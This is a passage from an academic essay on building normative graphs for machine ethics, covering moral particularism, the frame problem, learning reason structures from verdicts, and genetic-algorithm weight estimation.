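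Neither system was made for normative graphs. A graph of an argument differs from a graph of a decision because it contains what somebody argued, including bad reasons, and leaves out whatever they took for granted. The method should work best on texts that explain their conclusions, such as the opinions of the engineers' ethics board. A bare description of a child, a cake and a video call contains no argument to extract, so a model would have to propose the considerations before connecting them. Jahn and colleagues also draw GRACE's reason theory as a graph, but its links come from an adviser's objections.

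### Whether the considerations explain the verdict

Language models can change their verdicts when nothing morally relevant has changed. van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements from four models on rewritten versions of everyday dilemmas. For 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from a different point of view. The language of the prompt also affects verdicts, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. A designer could reduce such effects by asking about several versions of a case and combining the resulting lists of considerations, though this would not recover a consideration missing from all of them.

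*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests four models by putting short stories, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before moral questions. In one set of everyday dilemmas, the stories moved the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 percentage points on average, but the moral values the models cited in their explanations did not change significantly. This suggests that something other than the cited values was affecting the verdicts. The evidence is limited because the researchers sorted values into only five broad categories and three of the four models were small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was less sensitive to the stories.

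*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the same concern about moral explanations in general, citing research in which reasoning models routinely gave reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. Considerations can still influence a verdict if the model has to work through them before giving it. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), prompts that introduced values and ethical theories improved the verdicts of a small Llama model on the Value Kaleidoscope data.

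A normative graph avoids much of this problem, because the graph's arithmetic produces the verdict. If a language model suggests a relevant consideration, it doesn't matter whether that consideration would have affected the model's own decision. The problem returns if the designer also uses the model to label the training cases. Suppose an irrelevant story about a foul smell makes the model judge some acts more harshly. The smell isn't an input to the genetic algorithm of Alcaraz and colleagues, so the algorithm would fit those verdicts by giving too much weight to whatever reasons against the acts happened to be listed. A designer can avoid this by taking the suggestions from a language model and the verdicts from people.

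## Can the relevant considerations be listed at all?

Ethicists, judges, the public and language models can all suggest considerations, but somebody still has to list them. Some philosophers think no such list could be complete. Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can count in opposite directions in different cases. Martha Nussbaum argues that some of the facts that matter morally occur only once. A normative graph can handle facts that vary in direction much better than facts that occur only once.

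### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy is a holist about reasons, which means he thinks a fact can be a reason for an act in one context and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, begins with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The red appearance is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and no reason at all to believe that it is red. Reasons for action can reverse too. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour if you are protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

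Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles. One of his targets is Ross's principle that a promise always counts in favour of doing what you promised. If you have promised not to keep your next three promises, it is doubtful whether your next promise gives you any reason to keep it. Dancy also asks how anyone who sees that a fact matters in one case could tell that it must matter in the same way everywhere else. Since reasons outside morality vary with context, he thinks it would be strange if moral reasons did not.

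A graph can represent even a consideration that counts against an act in one case and in favor of it in another. A designer could enter an act's illegality twice, once as a reason against the act and once as a reason for it. The fact that the law wrongly interferes in private life would undercut the first reason, and the fact that the law is legitimate would undercut the second, so only one entry would have any weight in a given case.

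Holism does not by itself rule out a finite description. The cake graph has only seven considerations, yet your promise is a reason to eat the cake in some of its cases and no reason in others. *Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2007) examines Dancy's argument using default logic, and a finite set of default rules can produce the same variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness is a reason to promote it only when doing so is consistent with the categorical imperative.

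Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principle that happened to hold would be a "cosmic accident". This would matter to a designer, because a machine has to extend a pattern to cases nobody has examined, and a coincidental pattern may not hold there. But holism doesn't show that the pattern is a coincidence. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that malicious pleasures don't count.

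The philosopher Selim Berker thinks particularists must also deny that any finite formula turns the reasons in a case into a verdict. This denial would rule out the additive rule of Alcaraz and colleagues, and any replacement for it. Berker argues that it would undermine particularism as well, because it is hard to explain what "counting in favour" means if there is no general way for reasons to combine.

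### Exceptions to exceptions

Undercutters can represent exceptions in a graph, but somebody has to list them too. Dancy imagines a defender of principles who keeps adding conditions: a promise counts as a reason if the promised act is not immoral, if nobody forced you to make the promise, and so on. He objects that the promise combined with these conditions is no longer a reason. The absence of coercion allows the promise to be a reason for keeping it, but is not itself such a reason. A graph preserves this distinction by keeping the promise and the coercion as separate entries.

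Dancy's other complaint, that the process has no obvious stopping point, is harder to answer. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) pursues the exceptions to promise-keeping further. The last column shows how a graph could represent each exception.

| Added fact | Does the promise still count? | Entry in a graph |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forced you to make the promise | no | undercutter of the promise |
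| They forced you to promise not to harm innocent people | yes | undercutter of the coercion |
| You promised to kill your friend's enemy | no | undercutter of the promise |
| You promised to strangle a neighbour's cat | no | undercutter of the promise |
| The person you promised has asked you not to keep the promise | no | undercutter of the promise |
| You made a foolish promise to yourself | no | undercutter of the promise |

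A designer could replace the entries for the killing and the cat with one, "the promised act is immoral". This shortens the list, but the machine then has to decide whether an act is immoral before it can decide whether a promise counts. It might need a second graph for that.

Tsu accepts that the exceptions to one principle may be finite in number, but doubts that people could manage the exceptions to every principle. A computer could store millions of exceptions, but the people who supply them would still have the limits Tsu describes.

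Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, argue that the list of potentially relevant features is manageable. They reason that wise people have limited minds yet reliably notice what matters in new situations, so the list must be short enough for them to track. Critics reply that even wise people may fail in completely new circumstances.

Their skill may also not consist in knowing a list. Tsu cites Paul Churchland's view that the brain, like a neural network, recognises moral features by their resemblance to typical examples. A network is finite, so on this view the skill has a finite description. But that description would consist of connection strengths, which nobody could copy into a graph as reasons and undercutters.

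### Facts that occur only once

John McDowell, whose work inspired Dancy, thought that any rules for what virtue requires, however carefully written, would eventually give an answer that seemed wrong if applied mechanically. Graff (2024), in a paper on the limits of artificial moral agents, calls this the uncodifiability thesis, the claim that no exhaustive set of general rules can specify which features of situations are morally relevant and how. The thesis is weaker than particularism because it allows that rules can be useful to someone with the judgement to apply them.

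Nussbaum's argument for the thesis concerns friendship. A good friend responds partly to traits that other people might share, such as shyness, but also to a history that only the two friends could have. General rules apply to features that can recur, so they leave out this history.

If she is right, graphs face a deeper problem than holism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, holism assumes that the same fact can recur, since otherwise it could not count differently in different cases. An undercutter can handle a recurring fact that sometimes stops counting, but a domain graph has no place for a fact that will never recur, and no set of training cases could show how much that fact weighs.

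It is hard to test whether such facts exist. Anyone who describes one, for example by saying that a friend sat with them every night after their father died, uses general words that could also be true of another friendship. Nussbaum can reply that the words leave something out, but then it is hard to show that the missing part would change what anyone ought to do. Her argument is most convincing about friends and family, and least convincing about decisions in which an official is supposed to treat no one as special.

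### The frame problem

Even if every relevant fact can be described, a machine still has to find the relevant ones among the rest. Cognitive scientists call this the frame problem, or the relevance problem. It arises for the theory that thinking consists of applying explicit rules to stored information. Such a system would seemingly have to check all of its information to determine what is relevant, and it has far too much to check.

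One of Tsu's examples shows why irrelevant facts are hard to set aside. The colour of your shoelaces hardly ever matters morally, but it does if you promised your girlfriend to wear yellow ones on your date. To dismiss the colour, a machine would have to establish that no promise or other fact makes it matter. Checking facts one at a time would not be enough, because they can matter in combination, and 50 facts have more than a quadrillion combinations. A rule to ignore irrelevant facts wouldn't help either, since the machine could apply it only after identifying which facts were irrelevant.

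Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the frame problem to ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). They argue that it supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality, and that people can master morality without such a system. The second claim is easier to accept, because people evidently notice what matters without checking everything. But it doesn't follow that morality has no system. Speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting rules, even though rules may still govern grammar.

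A domain graph spares the machine an open-ended search, because it has to check only for the considerations listed. The people who drew the graph had to do that search beforehand. The frame problem also looks less daunting for machines than it did in 2009, because language models learn from examples rather than applying written rules, and they can pick out many relevant features from a page of prose. The problem is therefore weak evidence that machines cannot notice what matters, but it remains a good reason not to expect a written list to anticipate everything.

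### Moral sensitivity

Graff's doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (Utrecht University, March 2026), argues that AI systems lack moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and how, so we can't trust them to respond to what matters morally across a wide range of situations. Graff's 2024 paper describes this skill as practical and partly perceptual. People acquire it through guided training, the way they learn to play jazz, and often see what they ought to do without reasoning it out.

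Graff imagines a healthcare robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine. Its designers give it a rule that it must alert his family if he refuses and this raises his risk of a lethal disease. But whether it should alert them also depends on whether he can make rational decisions and how overbearing his family is. The designers could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but people show concern through their tone of voice, the frequency of their visits and countless other signs. The robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which would be just as hard to write.

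This argument also applies to modifiers and undercutters. Graff considers a rule under which a machine disregards a promise once the other person has released it from the promise, which is the undercutter in the cake example. Such a rule still refers to a type of feature that somebody had to foresee. Graff also thinks hybrid systems have the same problem whenever a fixed set of rules constrains what they learn. A normative graph constrains learning in this way.

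Systems that learn everything from examples face a different objection. Suppose the man must avoid gluten, and the robot learns from examples to intervene when he tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the purpose is to protect his health. The robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, so when gluten-free bread comes on sale, it would stop him from buying that too. Graff adds that we can correct people by explaining what they did wrong, but we can only give a neural network more examples.

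That last contrast is now too sharp, because someone can tell a language model in ordinary words why gluten-free bread is safe. Graff's remaining worry is that we could not tell whether the model had really understood. A graph helps a little. When the robot gets a loaf wrong and the entry reads "contains gluten", an engineer can see that the robot has the right reason and is misidentifying the bread. It is much harder to tell a wrong reason from a misidentified loaf in a network trained only on verdicts.

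The argument also concerns machines that decide on their own. Someone acquiring the structure of a graph can use a machine's suggestions and rely on human sensitivity to judge them. Graff evidently sees some value in this division of labour. The thesis develops a "numeric default logic", which assigns numbers to default rules so that reasons can add up, and sketches a way to learn those numbers from data. The logic is meant for limited domains and closely resembles a normative graph.

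### Narrow domains

Graff accepts that a machine may not need moral sensitivity in a domain where people can specify nearly all the potentially relevant features and state without exceptions how they matter. Such domains are most likely where decision-makers act for a public body and should not use personal discretion. Graff's example is disaster triage, for which most countries already use checklists or decision trees.

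A triage checklist is finite partly because an authority has decided to ignore everything else. The British Medical Association's ventilator guideline, for example, left out whether a patient had dependents, despite public support for considering it. Officials may have good reasons to keep a list short, such as fairness and speed, but their decision doesn't show that the list includes every relevant consideration.

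The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when a checklist doesn't cover a case. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had made simple administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists blamed the scandal partly on officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider individual circumstances. Adding "innocent mistake" to a checklist would not have been enough, because it is hard to write general rules for recognising one.

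Richard Holton proposes stating principles in a way that makes this weakness explicit. On his account, the principle about lying is that an action is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts. The arithmetic of a normative graph assumes a similar condition, that nothing outside the graph bears on the case. The verdict is reliable only if this is true, and the arithmetic cannot be used to check it.

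An official or a language model could check the case for facts that match no entry but might matter. This takes less moral sensitivity than deciding the case, though still some, because the checker need not know whether the extra fact is a reason or an undercutter, or how much weight it has. A false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time.

Some machines may be worth using even if the list of relevant considerations is incomplete. Graff thinks driving may call for personal discretion, but we might still accept self-driving cars that sometimes make moral mistakes if they prevented many deaths.

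### Revision and rules of moral salience

A list can also start incomplete and improve, as the common law does. Graff objects that adding a rule fixes one failure and does nothing for the machine's general sensitivity. This is true of the machine, but the people who maintain the list can use their own sensitivity to look for related gaps. The greater danger is that nobody notices the failure. The Dutch tax office made false accusations for about fifteen years before investigations exposed them.

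Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, proposed in 1985 that people rely on "rules of moral salience". Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the principle behind your action, but you can't formulate that principle until you have noticed what matters in your situation. Herman's rules direct your attention to features such as lying, stealing or a need for help. They work before deliberation begins and don't determine what you should do. They would also fill a gap in Hooker and Kim's method, which tests an action plan but leaves people to identify the reasons in it.

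Herman keeps the rules simple so that they can guide attention, and accepts that they will have exceptions. Tsu argues that because the rules have exceptions, they cannot be the structure of moral perception, as Herman claims they are. They may pick out something irrelevant, such as a bluff in a game that allows bluffing, and leave out something relevant, such as the colour of someone's shoelaces in a case where it matters.

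These objections are weaker if the rules are only prompts for someone drawing a graph. A person who notices the bluff can consider it and leave it out. The shoelace colour doesn't need its own entry, because the promise is the reason to wear yellow laces, and listing the colour too would count that reason twice. Tsu replies that someone who takes promises seriously may still overlook the colour after a long day. But that is a failure to recognise what the promise requires, and a longer list would not prevent it.

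The shoelace example also suggests a way to decide what belongs on the list. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) worry that particularism flattens the moral landscape by allowing almost anything to count as a reason. Particularists can answer that some facts count by default. Pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, whereas facts about shoelaces need an explanation when they do matter. A designer could list the facts that count by default, along with whatever commonly cancels them, and leave the rest to a person or program that recognises how those entries apply in a case. This makes the list much shorter, but that person or program must still handle most of the open-ended variety.

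### Counting new considerations

Researchers could study this dispute by recording how often new considerations appear as cases in one domain accumulate. The opinions of the engineers' ethics board would be suitable, because there are hundreds of them and each includes the reasons for the decision. New considerations should become rare if a finite list is enough, but keep appearing if the sceptics are right.

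A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next consideration mentioned will be new:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of mentions so far and $f_1$ is the number of considerations that have appeared exactly once. Suppose 200 cases mention five considerations each, for a total of 1,000 mentions, and 30 considerations have appeared only once. The estimate is then 3% per mention. If mentions are independent, about 14% of new cases would contain at least one consideration that is not on the list.

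Researchers would have to count reasons separately from modifiers and undercutters. If McKeever and Ridge's argument is right, all of these counts will level off. Tsu's examples suggest that people could keep finding new exceptions long after they stop finding new reasons.

The count could level off merely because coders use headings as broad as "public safety", which almost any new fact will fit. To check for this, two people could separately apply the finished list to new cases. If they often disagreed about which entries applied, the list would be short only because it left the hard part, deciding what each entry covers, to their judgement. The board might also overlook considerations that its own code omits, so people outside the profession would need to read some of the same cases.

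The timing of new entries also matters. Graff expects new technologies to create situations that past examples do not cover, so a burst of new considerations after engineers began using AI would be unsurprising. Designers can plan to review a list when the technology changes. If new considerations kept appearing in a domain where little else was changing, that would be stronger evidence for the sceptics, because designers would never know when the list was safe to use.

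## What verdicts can and cannot reveal about the structure

Suppose a designer has a complete list of the considerations in a domain and a large set of cases labelled with the correct verdicts. The list doesn't specify which considerations are reasons, which are modifiers or undercutters, or what each one bears on. Alcaraz and colleagues use labelled cases to estimate weights. If a program could also use such cases to find the structure, nobody would have to draw the graph by hand.

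The main obstacle to learning the structure from verdicts is that different graphs can give the same verdict in every case, and then no number of cases will distinguish them. The number of possible graphs is a lesser obstacle. With two options and seven facts, as in the cake example, each fact could be a reason for or against either option, or could amplify, attenuate or undercut any of the other six. If each fact has exactly one role, there are $4 \times 25^6$ possible graphs without cycles, which is nearly a billion. A verdict on two options has three possible outcomes, so if no two graphs always gave the same verdicts, 19 perfectly chosen verdicts could in principle single out one.

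### A reason for one option or against the other

When A and B are the only options, a reason for A and an equally weighty reason against B have the same effect on the verdict, as do the two ways of entering the theft in the cake example. The verdict depends only on A's lead over B, $M_A - M_B$, and both reasons increase that lead by the same amount.

Suppose a hospital robot can reach the pharmacy by a corridor (A) or through a ward (B). When fact $p$ holds and nothing else matters, it must use the corridor. Someone who knows that $p$ stands for "patients are asleep in the ward" can see that it is a reason against B. A program that has only the symbol $p$ could equally well record it as a reason for A. The two readings lead to different verdicts when the robot can also cross a courtyard (C), which has nothing for or against it.

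| Role of $p$ | Options | Balance of A | Balance of B | Balance of C | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reason for A | A, B | 2 | 0 | – | A |
| reason against B | A, B | 0 | −2 | – | A |
| reason for A | A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| reason against B | A, B, C | 0 | −2 | 0 | A and C |

The two structures give different verdicts only if the third option, C, has a balance between 0 and 2. If the courtyard is flooded, both require the corridor, and if somebody in the courtyard urgently needs the robot, both require the courtyard.

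### A modifier or another reason

Types can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose you can spend the afternoon at your neighbour's house (A) or at home (B). He needs help moving furniture, which is a reason of weight 3 to go. Last year he refused to help you, a fact of weight 2. You might think his refusal is an attenuator, which makes his need count for less, or a separate reason to stay at home.

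| Facts present | If the refusal is an attenuator | If the refusal is a reason for B |
|---|---|---|
| He needs help | A 3, B 0: go | A 3, B 0: go |
| He needs help and refused last year | A 1, B 0: go | A 3, B 2: go |
| He refused last year but needs no help | A 0, B 0: either | A 0, B 2: stay |

Whenever he needs help, both structures give A a lead of 3 without the refusal and 1 with it. Adding more reasons for A or B won't distinguish the structures, but the third row does, because an attenuator has no effect when there is nothing to attenuate.

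The agreement in the first two rows depends on the weights and on there being only two options. An attenuator cannot push a weight below zero, so a refusal of weight 4 would produce a tie if it were an attenuator but would require you to stay at home if it were a reason. A third option could also distinguish the structures. A trip to the cinema with a balance of 2 would beat a visit worth 1 but lose to a visit worth 3.

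Sometimes the separating case cannot occur. In the cake example, your niece can't regret a theft she didn't commit. Suppose a program enters her regret as a reason of weight 2 for giving her the cake, instead of as an attenuator of the theft. The theft then counts 3 against giving and the regret counts 2 in favour, which has the same effect as an attenuated theft that counts 1 against. The two graphs agree in all 72 cases, and they would still agree if there were more options. Separating them would require a new consideration that undercuts the theft, such as her parents having already punished her for it. Her regret would then have no effect as an attenuator, but as a reason it would still add 2 in favour of giving.

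Undercutters are similarly hard to distinguish from strong attenuators. Your mother's release cancels a promise of weight 2, but so would an attenuator of weight 3. The two lead to different verdicts only if something amplifies the promise, such as your having solemnly sworn to keep it. You can't infer the weight of the release from the verdicts either, since an undercutter with any positive weight cancels the promise.

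### Different theories with the same verdicts

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, examine this problem for moral theories in general. They represent a theory by two components. The first is a function $N$ that picks out the properties that matter in each context $K$. The second is a weighing relation $\trianglerighteq$, which ranks sets of properties. Let $[K]$ be the options available in $K$, and let $N(x,K)$ be the relevant properties that option $x$ has there. The permissible options are then

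$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for all } y \in [K]\}$$

An option is permissible if its relevant properties rank at least as high as those of every available option. A graph that contains only reasons is roughly the special case in which every property has a positive or negative weight and sets of properties are ranked by their total weight.

Different pairs of components can produce the same verdicts in every context. One of Dietrich and List's examples is ethical egoism, the theory that everyone should pursue their own interests. In one version, the relevant property changes with the person choosing: Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and Ben's when Ben chooses. In another, a single property, "the agent's own welfare", matters for everybody. The two versions always give the same verdicts. Dietrich and List show more generally that if a theory they can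 represent treats different properties as relevant in different contexts, another theory gives the same verdicts while treating the same properties as relevant in every context. They compare this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that rival scientific theories can fit the same observations.

Verdicts are more informative once somebody has decided which properties are admissible. Dietrich and List use the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small piece, the guest must take the small one. If size is the only admissible property, no theory fits both verdicts, because the medium piece is as good as the small one in the first case and worse in the second. Some other property must matter, such as being the biggest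 piece on offer.

Dietrich and List give an exact condition for when this happens. One set of properties holds its own against another if, in at least one case, an option with the first set is permissible while an option with the second is available. Some theory fits the verdicts if and only if an option is permissible whenever its properties hold their own against those of every available option. The verdicts on the medium piece violate this condition, because its properties hold their own against the small piece's in the first case, yet it is forbidden in the second. GenEth's contradiction test is a simpler check of the same kind.

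However, if anything can count as a property, some theory will fit any verdicts at all. A theory could use properties as specific as "being this option in this context" and rank them to match the verdicts, but it would explain nothing. Less extreme redefinitions can also hide structure. The cake graph has an equivalent with no modifiers or undercutters, only six reasons:

- a promise from which nobody has released you (2 for eating)
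- your enjoyment (2 for eating)
- your niece's hunger (3 for giving)
- her enjoyment (2 for giving)
- a theft she does not regret (3 against giving)
- a theft she regrets (1 against giving)

This graph gives the same verdict as the original in all 72 cases. It is short only because the original has few modifiers. A reason with four independent modifiers would need 16 versions, each with its own weight.

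Dietrich and List conclude that anyone looking for a theory behind a set of verdicts must first decide, at least provisionally, which properties are admissible. Verdicts can show that the set of properties is too small, but a person has to supply the missing ones, as with GenEth.

### Whether the difference matters

The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks little is at stake when two theories agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about reasons should care which theory is right, because a moral theory should also explain why an act is right. An example from Knoks and Slavkovik supports this reply. One person donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another because most of its doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first responds to the situation correctly.

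Designers also have a practical reason to care about the structure behind the verdicts, because theories that agree on every possible verdict are rare compared with graphs that agree only on the cases collected so far. A hospital robot that treats sleeping patients as a reason to take the corridor will behave correctly until a route through the courtyard opens. If every training case with dying people also mentioned the doctors' eye colour, a program could give all the weight to eye colour and still fit the data. Even where two graphs always give the same verdicts, anyone trying to correct a machine's reasoning needs to know what that reasoning is.

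### Estimating weights when the structure is known

Alcaraz and colleagues avoided these problems in their 2024 experiments by giving their algorithm the correct structure. They generated a large random graph with five options and random weights between 0 and 5. They then drew 500 random subgraphs as cases and calculated which options were permissible in each. After deleting the weights, they used 200 cases for training and 300 for validation.

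The genetic algorithm searches for weights that reproduce the verdicts. It works with ten lists of weights, each containing one number for every consideration, and all the numbers start at 2.5. It then repeats four steps for 100 generations:

1. It scores each list by the number of training cases in which the list gives exactly the right set of permissible options.
2. It selects lists for the next generation, favouring those with high scores and keeping some of the best unchanged.
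3. It replaces 40% of the lists with new ones, made by cutting two parent lists at the same point and exchanging the parts.
4. It makes small random changes, replacing a weight with a random number between 0 and 5.

With 50 considerations, the additive rule gave the right set of permissible options in about 90% of the validation cases. With 100, it was still right in over 80%, although 200 training cases could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. In a short summary, Alcaraz and colleagues report at least 95% accuracy "under reasonable circumstances", which presumably means smaller graphs. Running time increased roughly in proportion to the number of considerations.

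They also tested how mistakes in the training verdicts affected the algorithm's accuracy. For each training case, they replaced the correct set of permissible options with a random one with a probability of 10, 20, 30 or 40%. They expected accuracy to fall quickly as the noise increased, but it hardly changed.

| Rule for final weights | All weights equal | Learned weights | Gain from learning | Learned weights, 40% noise |
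|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 28.3 points | 90.6% |
| Multiplicative | 69.1% | 92.1% | 23.0 points | 92.6% |
| First mixed rule | 72.6% | 94.7% | 22.1 points | 94.7% |
| Second mixed rule | 72.5% | 94.6% | 22.1 points | 94.2% |

Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that the correct structure explained much of this robustness. It probably also helped that the noise was random. Five options form 31 non-empty sets, so a random set seldom matches the verdict from any list of weights. The noise therefore lowers every list's score by a similar amount, and the best list still does best on the untouched cases. People's mistakes, however, tend to go in the same direction. If the people labelling the cases consistently gave too little weight to patients' autonomy, the algorithm would learn to do the same.

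### How much the structure contributes

To measure how much the structure contributes, Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration a weight of 2.5 and skipped the training. The table's first column of figures shows the results, averaged over 1,000 runs. Choosing one of the five options at random would match the right set at most a fifth of the time, so the structure evidently carries a lot of information even without good weights.

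They conclude that good weights account for "only around 30–40 percentage points" of accuracy, but their results suggest a smaller figure. Learned weights improved on equal ones by 22 to 28 points, assuming that the graphs in the two experiments were of similar size. The quoted figure is closer to the gap between equal weights and perfect accuracy, which is 27 to 38 points, but the learned weights were not perfectly accurate.

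Even 28 points may overstate how much the additive rule gains from having the true weights. When all weights are equal, one attenuator cancels a reason completely, and two options tie whenever they have the same number of unmodified reasons in their favour and nothing against them, so the rule will often permit several options where the true weights permit only one. Weights that varied slightly at random would break most of these ties, and some of the resulting verdicts would be right by luck. Alcaraz and colleagues report similar results when they set all the weights to a different shared value, but for the additive rule this was inevitable, because multiplying every weight by the same number never changes a verdict.

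None of these experiments measures how much harm a wrong structure does. In every run, the algorithm knew which considerations existed, what type each one was and what it bore on. Even the fourth experiment, which removed the information about weights, kept the structure. Alcaraz and colleagues plan to study whether the algorithm works better on graphs with fewer modifiers or more connections. That would show which correct structures are easiest to work with, but not the effect of an incorrect one.

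### Searching for a structure

Other researchers have used a genetic algorithm to search for the structure as well. Spieler, Potyka and Staab (2021), in *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms*, work with graphs in which arguments support or attack one another to varying degrees. Each candidate in their algorithm specifies which links exist. The program trains the weights of those links as it would train a small neural network, and then scores the candidate by

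$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{accuracy} \;+\; \lambda\cdot\frac{N_{\text{possible}} - N_{\text{actual}}}{N_{\text{possible}}}$$

where $N_{\text{possible}}$ is the number of links the graph could have, $N_{\text{actual}}$ is the number it does have, and $\lambda$ sets how much a sparse graph is worth compared with an accurate one. Spieler and colleagues favour sparse graphs because people can read them more easily. They tested the method on standard data about irises, incomes and mushrooms, and found it comparable to decision trees in both accuracy and readability.

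The preference for fewer links wouldn't resolve the ambiguities in moral cases. A reason for A and a reason against B each take one link, as do an attenuator and a separate reason, so the choice between them would be arbitrary. The preference could also remove an important link. Suppose there are 50 possible links and $\lambda$ is 0.2. Deleting a link then raises the score by 0.004 because the graph is sparser. If the link changes the verdict in fewer than one case in 200, the loss of accuracy lowers the score by less than that, so the algorithm will tend to drop the link. A patient's withdrawal of consent might be that rare in the data and still be decisive when it happens.

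Spieler and colleagues' graphs also have a middle layer of arguments that training creates. A person would have to work out what, if anything, each one stands for.

The algorithm in Alcaraz's thesis that produces universal and contextual graphs also learns their structure, by extracting arguments and the relations between them from advisers' decisions. Alcaraz compares its accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets and separately examines the explanations it generates. Examining the explanations is essential because an accurate graph can still have the wrong structure.

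### A test with wrong structures

Alcaraz and colleagues' experiments would need only a small change to measure what a wrong structure costs:

1. Generate a random graph with known weights, and use it to produce cases and verdicts as before.
2. Make a copy of the graph and introduce one kind of error. For example, delete some considerations, turn attenuators into reasons, reverse polarities or attach modifiers to the wrong targets.
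3. Use the genetic algorithm to fit weights to the faulty copy.
4. Measure its accuracy on ordinary validation cases, and on a second set with unusual combinations of facts or additional options.

Researchers could repeat this with errors in 5, 10 and 20% of the considerations. They should test each kind of error separately, since some are likely to do much more damage than others. For example, entering the niece's regret as a reason for giving her the cake would do no harm in any of the 72 cases. Confusing a reason for one option with a reason against another would be harmless with two options but probably not with five.

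The second validation set matters because learned weights can partly compensate for a faulty structure. If your neighbour nearly always needed help in the training cases that mentioned his refusal, a graph with the refusal in the wrong role would score well on similar cases. Its mistakes would show up only in cases where he needed nothing.

In the existing results, having no information about the weights lowers accuracy by 22 to 28 points. If errors in 10% of the considerations lowered it by more than that, designers should spend most of their effort on checking the structure. If the loss were only a few points, even on unusual cases, a rough graph from an expert or a language model might be good enough to start with.

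### Evidence that separates structures

Asking people for their reasons is the quickest way to resolve many ambiguities. Someone who explains that the theft matters less because your niece is sorry has identified a modifier and its target, which a designer could not infer even from verdicts on all 72 cases. Rulings that state reasons provide some of this information, but they may not show whether a consideration is a modifier or a reason. People can also be wrong about why they reached a verdict, so a designer could use their explanations to propose a structure and then look for verdicts that conflict with it.

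Minimal pairs, cases that differ in only one fact, can provide such verdicts. They work best when the decision is close. In the neighbour example, his refusal reduces A's lead from 3 to 1 but doesn't change the verdict, so a careless observer might conclude that the refusal is irrelevant. If you also have chores at home, a reason of weight 2 to stay, two pairs are enough to establish the refusal's role.

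| Reason to go (weight 3) | Without the refusal | With it, as an attenuator of his need | With it, as a reason to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| He needs help | go | stay | stay |
| You left your wallet at his house | go | go | stay |

In the first pair, the verdict changes whichever role the refusal has, which shows that the refusal matters. The second pair replaces his need with another reason of the same weight. If the refusal only makes his need count for less, it has no effect on your reason to fetch your wallet.

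Designing such pairs requires a rough idea of the weights, which the genetic algorithm could provide. A program could also keep several structures that fit all the verdicts so far and search for a case on which they disagree. A person's verdict on that case would rule out at least one structure, which a verdict on a random case often would not do.

Larger sets of options help in a different way, as the courtyard did for the hospital robot. But this test assumes that adding an option doesn't change how the existing ones compare. Yu and colleagues divide this assumption into two parts. Reason independence means that the reasons for an option don't depend on the alternatives it is compared with, and weight independence means that the weights of those reasons don't either.

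Tucker's theory allows both to fail. In his example, formalised by Yu and colleagues, you can watch a child trapped in a burning building, save the child and suffer severe burns, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. If you can only watch or save the child, both are permissible, because avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and the child's need has a requiring weight of only 100. If you can also go to the café, you would avoid the burns there too, so they no longer give you a reason to watch rather than go. The promise's requiring weight of 25 is then enough to make watching impermissible. A program that carried the 500 over to the comparison between watching and going to the café would wrongly permit watching.

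Verdicts can at least reveal this failure if people judge the same options with and without the café. If watching and saving are both permissible when they are the only options, the additive rule requires their balances to be equal. If those balances stay fixed when the café is added, either both options remain permissible or neither does. But on Tucker's account, you may then still save the child and may no longer watch, so no graph with fixed balances for those two options can fit the verdicts in both cases.

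## Where the options come from

In Tucker's café example, adding an option changed how much a reason weighed. In a normative graph the weights stay fixed, but a new option can still change a verdict, because only the options with the highest balance are permissible. In a starker example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether you may kill Steve depends on whether killing him is the only way to stop him from killing your family.

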